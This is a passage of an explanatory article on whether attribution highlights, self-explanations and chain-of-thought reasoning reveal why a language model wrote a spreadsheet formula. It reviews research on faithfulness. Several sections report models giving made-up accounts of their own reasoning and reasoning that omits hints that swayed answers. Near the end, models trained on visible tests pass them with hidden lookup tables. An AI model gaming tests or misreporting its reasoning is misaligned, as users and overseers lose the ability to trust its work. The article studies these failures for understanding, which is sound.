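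Attention weights are also an unreliable shortcut. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention-based methods have been accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, attention gave no useful information about whether a part of the prompt made the output more or less likely. The user of the discount formula therefore can't use attention to find out whether "over" favoured `>=` or `>`.

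### Making the model use some words more

If ignoring part of a prompt causes errors, giving that part more influence should correct some of them. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, tested this on six open models. Their method runs the model twice at each step, once with the full prompt and once with selected words masked. The difference between the two results estimates the influence of those words, and the method then amplifies it:

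new score = ω × score with the full prompt + (1 − ω) × score with the words masked

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. If ω is 1, the scores stay the same. Tian and Zhang found that an ω of 1.25, which adds a quarter of the difference to the original score, worked well across models and tasks.

In the discount example, suppose the user selects "over 500". With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

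| Sign | Phrase masked | Full prompt | ω = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` | 1.00 | 2.37 | 2.71 |
| `>` | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The lead of `>=` grows from 0.37 to 0.46, so the wrong sign becomes even more likely. Giving a phrase more influence helps if the phrase had too little effect on the output, but if the model interprets the phrase wrongly, more influence also strengthens the error.

Overlooked words seem to cause errors. The method raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 12.9 percentage points, from 75.6% to 88.5% for one model on HumanEval, a collection of Python tasks. That figure overstates the benefit because the method was used only when the original code had failed a test, so the model got a second try at its failures and could not lose any of its successes. When Tian and Zhang ran the method without using test results, the average gain on HumanEval was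 4.7 points.

The gain was also larger for longer prompts. With the method switched on for every task, it averaged 11.7 points for the longest third of the HumanEval prompts and 1.1 points for the shortest third. Tian and Zhang had found that models' attention to the prompt falls as they write more code. That problem is unlikely to matter much when a one-line request produces a one-line formula, though it might with a long prompt that has several tables.

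Tian and Zhang also tried amplifying only the words that Kou and colleagues' programmers had marked. On HumanEval, this gained 3.66 points on average, compared with 5.48 for amplifying the whole task description. The words people consider essential evidently affect the models, but other words seem to help too. Tian and Zhang suggest that a model needs different words at different steps, and that even separators may carry useful signals. They didn't test amplifying an equal number of random words, so we can't tell how much better the programmers' choices were than chance.

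### Words that aren't in the prompt

A highlight can only colour words that are in the prompt, so it cannot show what the prompt leaves out. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,749 prompts for Python code, written by 80 students who had taken one programming course. They wanted to know whether the prompts failed because the students used the wrong technical terms or because they left out information.

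To test the effect of wording, the researchers replaced terms in the prompts with alternatives that students had used, such as "whole number" for "integer". Three models wrote code from each version, with 200 attempts per prompt. Some replacements reduced the success rate, but correcting a nonstandard term rarely improved it. Prompts with missing information almost always failed. In one task, a student correctly described how to add up a shopping bill with tax, but the code failed until the student asked for the total to be rounded to two decimal places.

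The evidence about wording is stronger than the evidence about missing information, because the researchers changed the wording but only observed which details the students included. Still, no highlighting method could have coloured the instruction missing from the student's first prompt in the rounding example. The discount request also has no instruction for blank customer types, as in row 6, and the user could study a perfect highlight of it without thinking of that case.

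The finding also doesn't rule out an effect of "over". One word can have a strong effect even when the average effect is weak, and Lucchetti and colleagues replaced programming terms, not everyday words for limits. The only way to find out for a given model is to test "over" against "more than" repeatedly.

### Highlighting doubtful parts of the formula

Uncertainty highlights look similar to prompt highlights but mark the output instead of the prompt. They show which parts of the formula may need checking, but not where those parts came from. In the discount formula, such a highlight might colour the mistaken `>=`, which the model wrote with a probability of only 0.58.

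Probability is an imperfect sign of doubt, though, partly because it depends on how many ways there are to write the same thing. A model might split its probability between `B2*0.1` and `B2*10%`, which give the same result, and a highlight there would waste the user's time. A model can also give a high probability to a misreading. If the model had given `>=` a probability of 0.97, the mistake would not be highlighted.

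Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues compared two kinds of uncertainty highlight in their 2023 paper *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Thirty programmers worked with code completions under three conditions: no highlights, highlights on the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, and highlights on the tokens a programmer was predicted to be most likely to edit. The highlights based on the model's probabilities were no better than none. With the highlights based on predicted edits, participants worked faster and made more targeted changes, and they preferred these highlights.

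Users care whether the code needs changing, which is what predicted edits try to estimate. If a spreadsheet tool had records of people correcting `>=` to `>` after asking for amounts "over" a limit, it could flag the `>=` even when the model was confident. It would need many such corrections to learn from, and it could still miss an error that people rarely notice.

HiLDe, a code completion assistant that Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues presented in 2025, highlights important decisions the model made while writing and also lets the user explore other options at those points. In a study with 18 participants on security-related tasks, people produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe than with an ordinary completion assistant. The tasks were quite different from writing formulas, and the study can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the alternatives.

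For the discount formula, a display like this could show `>` next to the highlighted `>=`. The user could then choose between "more than 500" and "500 or more" without having to spot the problem themselves. To find out why the model had chosen `>=`, they would still have to test changes to the prompt.

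## Can a model report why it wrote the formula?

Testing changes to a prompt can require generating hundreds of formulas, whereas asking the model takes one message. Suppose the user of the discount formula asks why it contains `>=` instead of `>`, and the model answers that it used `>=` to cover the order of exactly 500 in row 3. This answer is a self-explanation, which is text a model produces when asked why it gave an earlier output. Unlike a prompt highlight, a self-explanation can describe how part of the prompt affected the output, but it may not be true.

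### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model gives for its output aren't really explanations. When a user asks why it wrote a formula, the model predicts more tokens without inspecting how it wrote the formula. Sarkar argues that a real explanation would draw on the training data, the parameters or the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) that produced the formula. If the model can't access this information while it writes the reasons, the reasons can't reflect it. He calls such reasons an "exoplanation" because they are outside the process they are supposed to describe.

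In Sarkar's view, the reasons are ordinary generated text even if the user asks for them in the same message as the formula, though the request may change the formula, perhaps for the better. His example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was.

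Sarkar contrasts exoplanations with the attribution methods LIME and SHAP, which he counts as explanations of a model's mechanism. But these methods don't need a model's parameters or activations either. Their scores are evidence about the model because they come from an experiment, and a user can test a self-explanation with the same kind of experiment. Sarkar's argument is therefore a good reason not to accept a model's stated reasons without evidence, but it doesn't show that they are always false. A model could correctly say that it took the threshold from "over 500" even if it says so only because that is the obvious source.

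Sarkar also doubts that users often need this kind of explanation, because they want to know whether the output is correct and how to fix it. He gives the example of a system that generates spreadsheet formulas, where he considers it far more important to explain what the formula does than how the model produced it. He thinks a model asked to explain itself should say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. For the discount formula, one argument against `>=` is that "over 500" normally excludes 500. Pointing this out would help the user more than any account of the model's reasons.

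The reasons matter more when the same mistake keeps coming back. A user who asks for similar formulas every week would want to know whether to reword the request, clean up the sample data or change another formula in the sheet.

### What the model can still access

Sarkar's argument depends on the model having no access to the process that produced the formula, but the model has some access when the user asks later in the same conversation why it wrote the formula.

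For every token in a conversation, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called an internal state. The states at `B2`, the last token before the comparison sign, reflect whatever in the prompt made `>=` more likely than `>`. When the user asks about the sign, the request, the table and the formula are still in the conversation, and the software has either kept their states in memory or has the model compute the same ones again. As the model writes its explanation, its attention heads can draw on these states, just as they drew on the states of the request while it was writing the formula.

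This access doesn't include the probabilities, such as the invented 0.58 for `>=` and 0.40 for `>`, because the model computes them after its last layer, where attention heads can't read them. The model gets back only the chosen token, which doesn't show whether chance decided between the two operators. The states also don't record which training examples taught the model to treat "over" as including the limit.

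In a fresh session that contains only the formula, the model has none of the states that led to it, so it can only guess why the formula contains `>=`.

A model can access these states, but it may not use them when it explains itself. Models learn to give explanations largely from text in which people describe their own reasons or somebody else's, never the model's states. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a self-explanation draws on those states.

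### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's account of itself was wrong. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. Together, these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

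The school method does give 95, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal that the model had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding internally. The same could happen with formulas. Tutorials usually explain a `>=500` by citing the rule it implements, so a model may do so too, even if it copied the `>=` from another column.

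This evidence comes from one sum and one model, which is no longer recent. The tracing method captures only part of what a model computes, and Anthropic warns that its tools may distort some of the results. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, the researchers needed several hours to understand the results, so nobody will check everyday formulas this way. Still, the states that produced the sum were present in the conversation, and the model's explanation didn't match them.

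### When earlier states did affect the answer

In another experiment, a model's answer did depend on the internal states that led to an earlier output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own reply, then asked in the next message whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

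Lindsey then repeated the test but altered the model's activations. To find a pattern that represents bread, he compared the activations for a prompt about bread with the average for prompts about other words. He added this pattern to the activations on the sentence before the inserted answer. Although the text was unchanged, Claude Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident less often. In 50 pairs of sentences and words, the pattern for the inserted word had a larger effect than the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the inserted word's pattern after the answer had no similar effect.

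The model's judgement of its earlier answer therefore depended partly on states from before that answer. This is evidence that a model can have some access to what led to its output. But its stated reasons can be unreliable. When the model in the experiment accepted the inserted word as its own, it made up a reason for having used it. A model asked about the discount formula might likewise have some basis for saying whether it meant to include 500, but still invent the reason.

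Lindsey also told models that he might add a pattern representing a concept to their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the pattern and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to notice one in the 100 trials without a pattern. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study and generally did best, so newer models may do better. But Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable, and he told the models what to look for, which users asking about a formula can't do.

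Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models noticed. They ran a similar test on open models, because people outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations. They also added a third type of trial, in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often tell altered activations from normal ones, but they also frequently reported altered activations when the researchers had changed only the prompt. The models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of change apart, even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers.

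These models may just have detected that something was unusual. That explains the "bread" experiment less well, because a pattern for an unrelated word is also unusual but had less effect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set a high standard for introspection, requiring evidence that a model represents its own states as states and doesn't merely react to them. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, and could do so reliably without monitoring anything in their sense. This distinction matters for deciding whether models introspect, but a spreadsheet user who wants to know where `>=` came from would be satisfied with an accurate simple rule.

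### Reports that anyone could give

People can know that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, which means knowing your own states in a way that others can't. A model might have privileged access to what influenced its formula, or it might read the conversation and make a sensible guess, as any other reader could.

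An early study of self-reported influences couldn't distinguish between the two. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and score the importance of each word. They compared these scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which deletes one word at a time. The table compares the methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures from the previous section, when ChatGPT classified each sentence before scoring its words.

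| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Judgement changed after deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| ChatGPT itself | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME's on the first two measures. ChatGPT produced its scores along with the judgement, whereas LIME needed, on average, 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation. Occlusion has a built-in advantage in the last column because it chooses words by the effect of deleting them.

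The methods had similar results but often disagreed about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suspect that their tests may be too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones. ChatGPT's confidence, which it stated as a number in its answer, often didn't change when they deleted a word. Sentences also averaged 18 words but had only about six different importance scores each, mostly round numbers.

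A simpler reason the study provides little evidence about access is that ChatGPT could have guessed which words were important, as GPT-5-mini did in the check by Vitale and colleagues. For example, anyone can guess that "wonderful" matters in a film review.

Two later papers disagree about this problem. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection. One of their tests asked a model to work out its own temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, from text it had just written. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures. Any reader can see that text sampled at a high temperature tends to look odd.

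Song and colleagues call a process introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same or less computation. A user can apply this standard to a formula by showing the whole conversation to a different model and asking why the first one wrote `>=`. If both models answer equally well, the first has no special authority on why it wrote the formula that way, even if its answer is right.

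Researchers can easily overestimate a model's privileged access to its own workings, even when they take the correct answers from inside the model. In one earlier experiment, models learned from examples to predict how strongly they would stick to a known fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. The researchers had derived the correct answers from the models' activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel gave a simple classifier only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". On one of the two measures, the classifier predicted the correct category 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma-3-27B.

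### Training a model to report its influences

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It describes one positive result by Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But in another study, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical didn't match their own probabilities any better than they matched other models' probabilities.

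Models can also report habits they acquired in training. As Lindsey recounts, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options by giving their features randomly chosen weights. The model could then state these weights accurately without seeing its own choices. Similarly, a model might be able to report that it tends to read "over" as including the limit. Even if that is true in general, it may not be why the model wrote `>=` in this formula.

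Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on a question much closer to the user's. They added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to the end of multiple-choice questions and recorded whether it changed the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the hint would change the answer and what the resulting answer would be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same task.

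| Model that made the prediction | Predictions about Qwen3-8B that were fully correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with training | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B said that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had aimed for it to matter in about half. It predicted the resulting answer correctly in 96.4% of cases where the hint made no difference, but in only 10.3% where it did. (The 8.9% in the table seems too low for a model that was usually right when nothing changed. Perhaps some of its answers lacked the exact wording the measure required.) So when an ordinary model denies an influence, the user learns very little.

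The difference between the two trained models suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, but another part of the study suggests that this advantage comes from similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described what individual patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represented as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100, not a significant difference). Qwen3-8B, which is from a different model family, scored 70.3.

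A spreadsheet company could use this approach by generating many formulas with and without a particular heading, sample row or neighbouring formula, then training a copy of its model to predict which of these changes would affect the formula. We don't know how well that would work, because hints on multiple-choice questions are much simpler than the influences in a real workbook. Because the copy would be explaining the original model, its reports would need checking whenever the company updated the original. Li and colleagues recommend checking such reports with more rigorous methods when much depends on them.

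### A test with an added column

Users can test self-explanations by adding a likely influence to the prompt and checking whether the model admits to it. For the discount formula, they could add a column called "Priority" with this formula:

`=IF(B2>=500,"Yes","No")`

The test works only if the assistant sends the model the sheet's formulas and not just their values.

The user asks for the discount formula 20 times without the new column and 20 times with it, each time in a new conversation. Whenever the formula contains `>=`, the user asks in the next message, "Why did you write `>=` instead of `>`?" It is best to turn off any reasoning the model writes before the formula, because the explanation could repeat that reasoning. The following results are invented and assume a model that writes `>=` less often than the one in the earlier examples.

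| | Without the column | With the column |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas requested | 20 | 20 |
| Formulas with `>=` | 4 | 17 |
| Explanations of `>=` that mention the column | – | 3 |

If about 4 of the 20 formulas would have contained `>=` anyway, the new column accounts for about 13 of the 17 that do. Only three explanations mention the column, so the model acknowledged its influence in at most 3 of those 13 cases, or about 23%. The share could be lower, because the model might have written `>=` without the column in some of the three.

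The figure of 13 assumes, among other things, that the 20 formulas without the column are a good guide to what would have happened in the other 20 conversations. With so few formulas, the difference of 13 has a standard error of about 2.4, so the column could plausibly account for 8 to 17 formulas. If it accounted for 8, the upper limit would rise to 3 of 8, or 38%.

Another assumption is that the column never changes the sign from `>=` to `>`. If it sometimes did, it would have to account for more than 13 of the formulas with `>=` to produce the same totals, and could account for up to 16, since three of the formulas written with the column contain `>`. The share of acknowledged cases would then be even smaller.

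The calculation also assumes that the `>=` in the new column caused the difference. Any extra column might have changed the formulas, for instance by making the prompt longer. To check, the user can run another 20 conversations in which the "Priority" column contains a formula without a comparison, such as `=ROUND(B2,0)`. If `>=` is still rare, the comparison in the original column is the likely cause.

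Nobody can say which of the 17 formulas make up the 13. If the 17 conversations are identical up to the question, so are the model's internal states, and the model couldn't identify the 13 either. In all 17, the column had raised the probability of `>=` from about 0.20 to about 0.85, so a fully informed model would mention the column every time. By that stricter standard, the model acknowledged the column's influence in 3 of 17 cases, or 18%.

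The question also shouldn't suggest a cause, because "Did the Priority column influence you?" encourages the model to say yes. The user should decide in advance what counts as a mention. "I matched the threshold in your Priority column" counts, but a description of the table that merely includes the column doesn't.

The three mentions don't prove that the model had access to its own states, because any reader can see the column. To test whether the model has information that an outsider lacks, the user can give the 17 conversations to a different model and ask why the first one wrote `>=`. If the second model's answers mention the column just as often, there is no reason to think that the first did more than guess.

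## Does the reasoning before the formula determine it?

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the discount request, a model might write (again an invented example): "The customer must be returning. 'Over 500' means strictly more than 500. The discount is 10% of the amount, but never more than 100." It then writes the formula.

`=IF(AND(B2>500,C2="Returning"),MIN(B2*0.1,100),0)`

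This time the formula is right, and the reasoning seems to show why. Reasoning written before the formula could have caused it, unlike the explanations that Sarkar criticises, which come afterwards.

### Two routes from the request to the formula

The model produces the reasoning and the formula in the same token-by-token loop. If R is the reasoning, the probability of getting both is:

P(R, formula | prompt) = P(R | prompt) × P(formula | prompt, R)

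The last factor contains both the prompt and R, so the comparison sign could depend on the reasoning, on the prompt directly, or on both. When the model chooses the sign, its attention heads can draw on "strictly more than 500" in the reasoning, but also on "over 500" in the request, the order of exactly 500 in the table, or a formula in the next column.

Reasoning can also determine the formula and still leave out what the user wants to know. Suppose the model writes "Treat 'over 500' as 500 or more" because a neighbouring formula uses `>=`. That sentence may well lead the model to use `>=` too, but the user won't learn from it that the neighbouring formula was the reason.

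The text on the screen may be only a summary of the model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, ChatGPT showed users a summary and hid the original, and other companies have since done the same with some of their models. The summary isn't part of the model's input when it writes the formula, so it can't have influenced the formula, and it may omit the one sentence of the original reasoning that did. Practice differs between products and changes often, so it is worth checking a product's documentation before treating the displayed text as the model's reasoning.

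### Comparing the reasoning with the formula

The easiest check is to compare the formula with the reasoning. If the reasoning contains "strictly more than 500" and the formula uses `>=`, that phrase didn't determine the operator. A match is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the model could have taken both the phrase and the operator from the request.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, describe a "Reasoning-Implementation Gap" in code. They found sound reasoning followed by programs that failed over something minor, such as a missing import, and flawed reasoning followed by programs that happened to pass their tests. To get clean examples of good and bad reasoning for a benchmark, they used GPT-4o to check whether each program carried out the plan in its reasoning, and discarded those that didn't. Two of the researchers then repeated the check by hand. For the discount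 formula, testing an order of exactly 500 makes the same check, because the result shows whether the formula carries out "strictly more than 500".

### Changing a sentence in the reasoning

To find out whether the reasoning causes the formula, someone has to change the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot from task to task.

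For the discount formula, the obvious edit is from "strictly more than 500" to "at least 500". The tester puts the edited reasoning in place of the model's own and has the model write the formula 100 times. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the last row uses the earlier probability of 0.58):

| Reasoning in place before the formula | Formulas with `>=` |
|---|---|
| "… strictly more than 500 …" | 3 |
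| "… at least 500 …" | 91 |
| None | 58 |

Here the sentence clearly controls the sign. But the tester has to change every sentence that mentions the limit, because a later one such as "so the order must be above 500" could cancel the edit.

Suppose the model writes `>=` only 5 times after "at least 500". It may have ignored the reasoning and taken the sign straight from the request, or it may have used the reasoning, noticed that "at least 500" contradicts "over 500", and corrected it. The formulas would be the same in both cases.

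Letting the model continue its reasoning after the edit can help, because it may write a correction such as "Wait, 'over 500' excludes 500." If it doesn't, the ambiguity remains. Another option is to insert something the request doesn't contradict, such as "Round the discount to two decimals." The model has nothing to correct in that sentence, so if the formula doesn't use ROUND, the model probably ignored it. That result would apply only to rounding, and the model might still rely on its reasoning for the threshold.

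Users of commercial assistants usually can't run these tests. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, note that closed models often have safeguards, such as signature checks, that hinder editing of the reasoning. When the researchers put the edited reasoning into a conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

### What RFEval measures

Han and colleagues ran an error-insertion test on 12 open models, using 7,186 tasks, of which 861 were code generation. For each task, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning. The researchers placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with an ordinary run of the same task.

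They call a case faithful if it meets two conditions. Both runs must be consistent, meaning that the reasoning and the answer agree, or any change of position comes with an explicit statement of what was wrong. The inserted reasoning must also influence the model, so that its later reasoning or its answer differs in position from the ordinary run. The test includes only cases where the inserted text contradicts the model's original position, because otherwise no change would be expected.

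In the discount example, the position is whether an order of exactly 500 qualifies. In the ordinary run it doesn't, and the formula uses `>`. The inserted text says "at least 500". By these rules, four possible continuations would score as follows:

| What the model writes next | Consistent? | Influenced? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So 500 qualifies", then `>=` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "So 500 qualifies", then `>` with no comment | No | Yes | No |
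| "That's wrong, 'over 500' excludes 500", then `>` | Yes | No | No |
| "So only orders above 500 qualify", then `>` | No | No | No |

When the model openly corrects a planted error, a reader can follow exactly what happened, but the case still fails the test because the model writes the same formula it would have written without the error. A model that is good at spotting planted errors can therefore get a low score even if it always states what it is correcting.

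Across all seven task types, 50.3% of cases were faithful by this definition. Code generation had the lowest rate at 24.2%, ranging from 12.3% for Magistral-Small to 38.3% for a small model based on DeepSeek-R1. Han and colleagues suggest that tasks like coding tolerate few local errors, so models have to correct the flawed reasoning to finish, and often do so without mentioning the correction.

That is plausible, but the scoring may also lower the figure for code. The researchers used o3 to judge the position of the reasoning, but they used public tests to decide whether the final program counted as correct. A sound plan followed by a program with a missing import would look like a contradiction between reasoning and answer, although Fan and colleagues treat it as an implementation slip. So the 24.2% figure doesn't mean that the reasoning was irrelevant in the other three quarters of cases.

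Some models first learn from worked examples and then go through reinforcement learning, which in this case mostly rewards correct final answers. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the faithfulness score across all tasks from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues think this happens because the rewards don't encourage models to keep their answers consistent with their reasoning. But the training could also have made the models better at rejecting planted errors, which would also lower the score.

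### Cutting the reasoning short

If the model would write the same formula after only the first sentence of its reasoning, the rest was unnecessary. In the discount example, cutting the text after "The customer must be returning" removes the sentence about the limit. If the model then writes `>` much less often, something in the removed text affected its choice of operator.

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, tried this with Python. They stored the reasoning of four open models and gave all or part of it to Qwen3-32B, which wrote the program with its own reasoning switched off. The table shows the share of the 164 HumanEval Pro tasks that Qwen3-32B solved.

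| Model that wrote the reasoning | All of it | First half | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.8% | 74.2% | 72.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7% | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 77.4% | 75.8% | 74.0% |

None of the drops is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the later reasoning is useless. All four models did worse with only the first quarter of their reasoning, which suggests a real loss that the test was too weak to confirm. Reasoning also had limited room to help, because many of these tasks can be solved without it. Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% of them with no reasoning.

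The experiment also doesn't quite test faithfulness, because Qwen3-32B wrote all the programs, regardless of which model wrote the reasoning. The results show how much of the text is enough for Qwen3-32B, but not whether QwQ-32B relied on the second half of its own reasoning when it wrote its own program.

In one of the study's examples, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning for a 12-line program, and the finished function was already in the reasoning 211 tokens before the end. If a model drafts the discount formula in its reasoning and then copies it out, the reasoning determines the formula, but only in a trivial sense. The user would still want to know why the draft contains `>=`, and the text before the draft may not mention the limit.

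### Replacing the reasoning

A tester can also swap in reasoning from another model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, gave code-writing models reasoning from either GPT-5-Mini or a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model, using the same template for both. The models solved 7.5% more tasks at the first attempt with GPT-5-Mini's reasoning, and they sometimes did worse with poor reasoning than with none.

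So the content of the reasoning can make the code better or worse, and the extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement. This is the best evidence here that a sentence like "at least 500" could damage a formula. But someone else supplied the text, and the models used it much as they would follow instructions in a prompt. They may treat their own reasoning differently.

A spreadsheet user can do something similar by asking the model for a written plan, changing "more than 500" to "at least 500", and pasting the plan into a new conversation with a request for the formula. This shows whether the model follows a plan it is given, but not whether it followed its own reasoning the first time.

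### Planting a hint

The tests so far involve changing the reasoning and checking the answer, but in a hint test, researchers change the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often for new questions, but their reasoning gave other reasons for the choice and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

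Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied hint tests to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now well out of date.

The "Priority" column from the previous section can serve as the hint for the discount formula. The user now leaves the reasoning switched on and checks whether the column appears in it, instead of asking about the column afterwards. If adding the column makes `>=` much more common but the column never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the formula.

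The column could have had its effect in two ways. It may have changed what the model wrote in its reasoning, or it may have acted on the sign directly. Someone who can edit the reasoning can separate these by keeping the reasoning fixed and removing only the column. These percentages are invented:

| Reasoning, kept the same | `>=` with the column | `>=` without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Compare the amount with 500." | 85% | 20% |
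| "The amount must be strictly more than 500." | 3% | 3% |

The column can affect the choice of sign only if the reasoning leaves that choice open, as the vague sentence does.

### Measuring how much bypasses the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this idea into a general measure. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, faithful reasoning should carry the relevant information from P through C to A, with little going straight from P to A. They set three requirements:

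- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who reads only the reasoning can predict the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to 0, so the prompt adds almost nothing once the reasoning is known.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a reader of "Compare the amount with 500" thinks `>` and `>=` are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If "strictly more than 500" makes the reader 97% sure of `>`, the entropy falls to about 0.19 bits. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the table above, the vague sentence fails on completeness because the column still changes the sign.

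To estimate completeness, Jia and colleagues block the attention from the answer to the prompt and measure how much the probabilities change:

D = Σ p(A | P, C) × log₂[ p(A | P, C) / p(A | C) ]

Suppose the full model gives `>=` a probability of 0.85 and the blocked model gives it 0.50, with the remaining probability on `>` in both cases. Then D is 0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.50) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.50), or about 0.39 bits. D would be 0 if the reasoning carried all the information the full model uses to choose between the two operators.

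However, the model computed its internal states for the reasoning with access to the prompt, so those states can carry information about the column even if the words don't mention it. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt doesn't remove that information, so D can be low even when a reader of the reasoning would never learn about the column.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy measure and gradient-based versions of the other measures ranked the two models correctly. One measure of necessity, based on blocking attention to the reasoning, reversed the order. This is a modest test, because random guessing would rank two models correctly half the time.

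### Lookup tables that the reasoning didn't mention

The same paper has the clearest case of code whose real basis is missing from the reasoning. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models, small open models from Google, to repair faulty programs. The prompt showed some of the tests, and training rewarded the models only for passing those tests.

A model can pass visible tests by storing the expected answers in a lookup table instead of repairing the program. The equivalent for the discount sheet would be:

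`=SWITCH(ROW(),2,80,4,100,0)`

This formula returns 80 in row 2, 100 in row 4 and 0 everywhere else, so it gives the discount the user wanted in all seven rows. It is more accurate on these rows than the original formula, which gets row 3 wrong. But it doesn't contain the user's rule, so any later order that qualifies will get no discount.

During training, the share of visible tests that the models passed rose to nearly 100%, while the share of hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common at the same time. With ordinary training, the reasoning almost never mentioned them and described an analysis of the fault instead. The reasoning counted as mentioning a table only if it contained code for one, so this measure would miss a model that described the trick in plain words. The researchers therefore also had a language model judge the reasoning.

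They then tried to make the reasoning more open by changing how the models learn from each reward. In the most stable version, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters. The models kept using lookup tables but mentioned the tables much more often in their reasoning. In a separate experiment, a model trained on ordinary maths problems became less likely during training to mention the wrong hints it followed. The new method prevented that decline, although the model followed wrong hints about as often as before.

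These were small models in a setting designed to encourage cheating, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a spreadsheet assistant hides a shortcut. But they show that training can produce the problem without anyone intending it. A user who distrusts a formula like the one above can expose the shortcut by running the formula on a new row, without reading any reasoning.

### Good reasoning can be unfaithful

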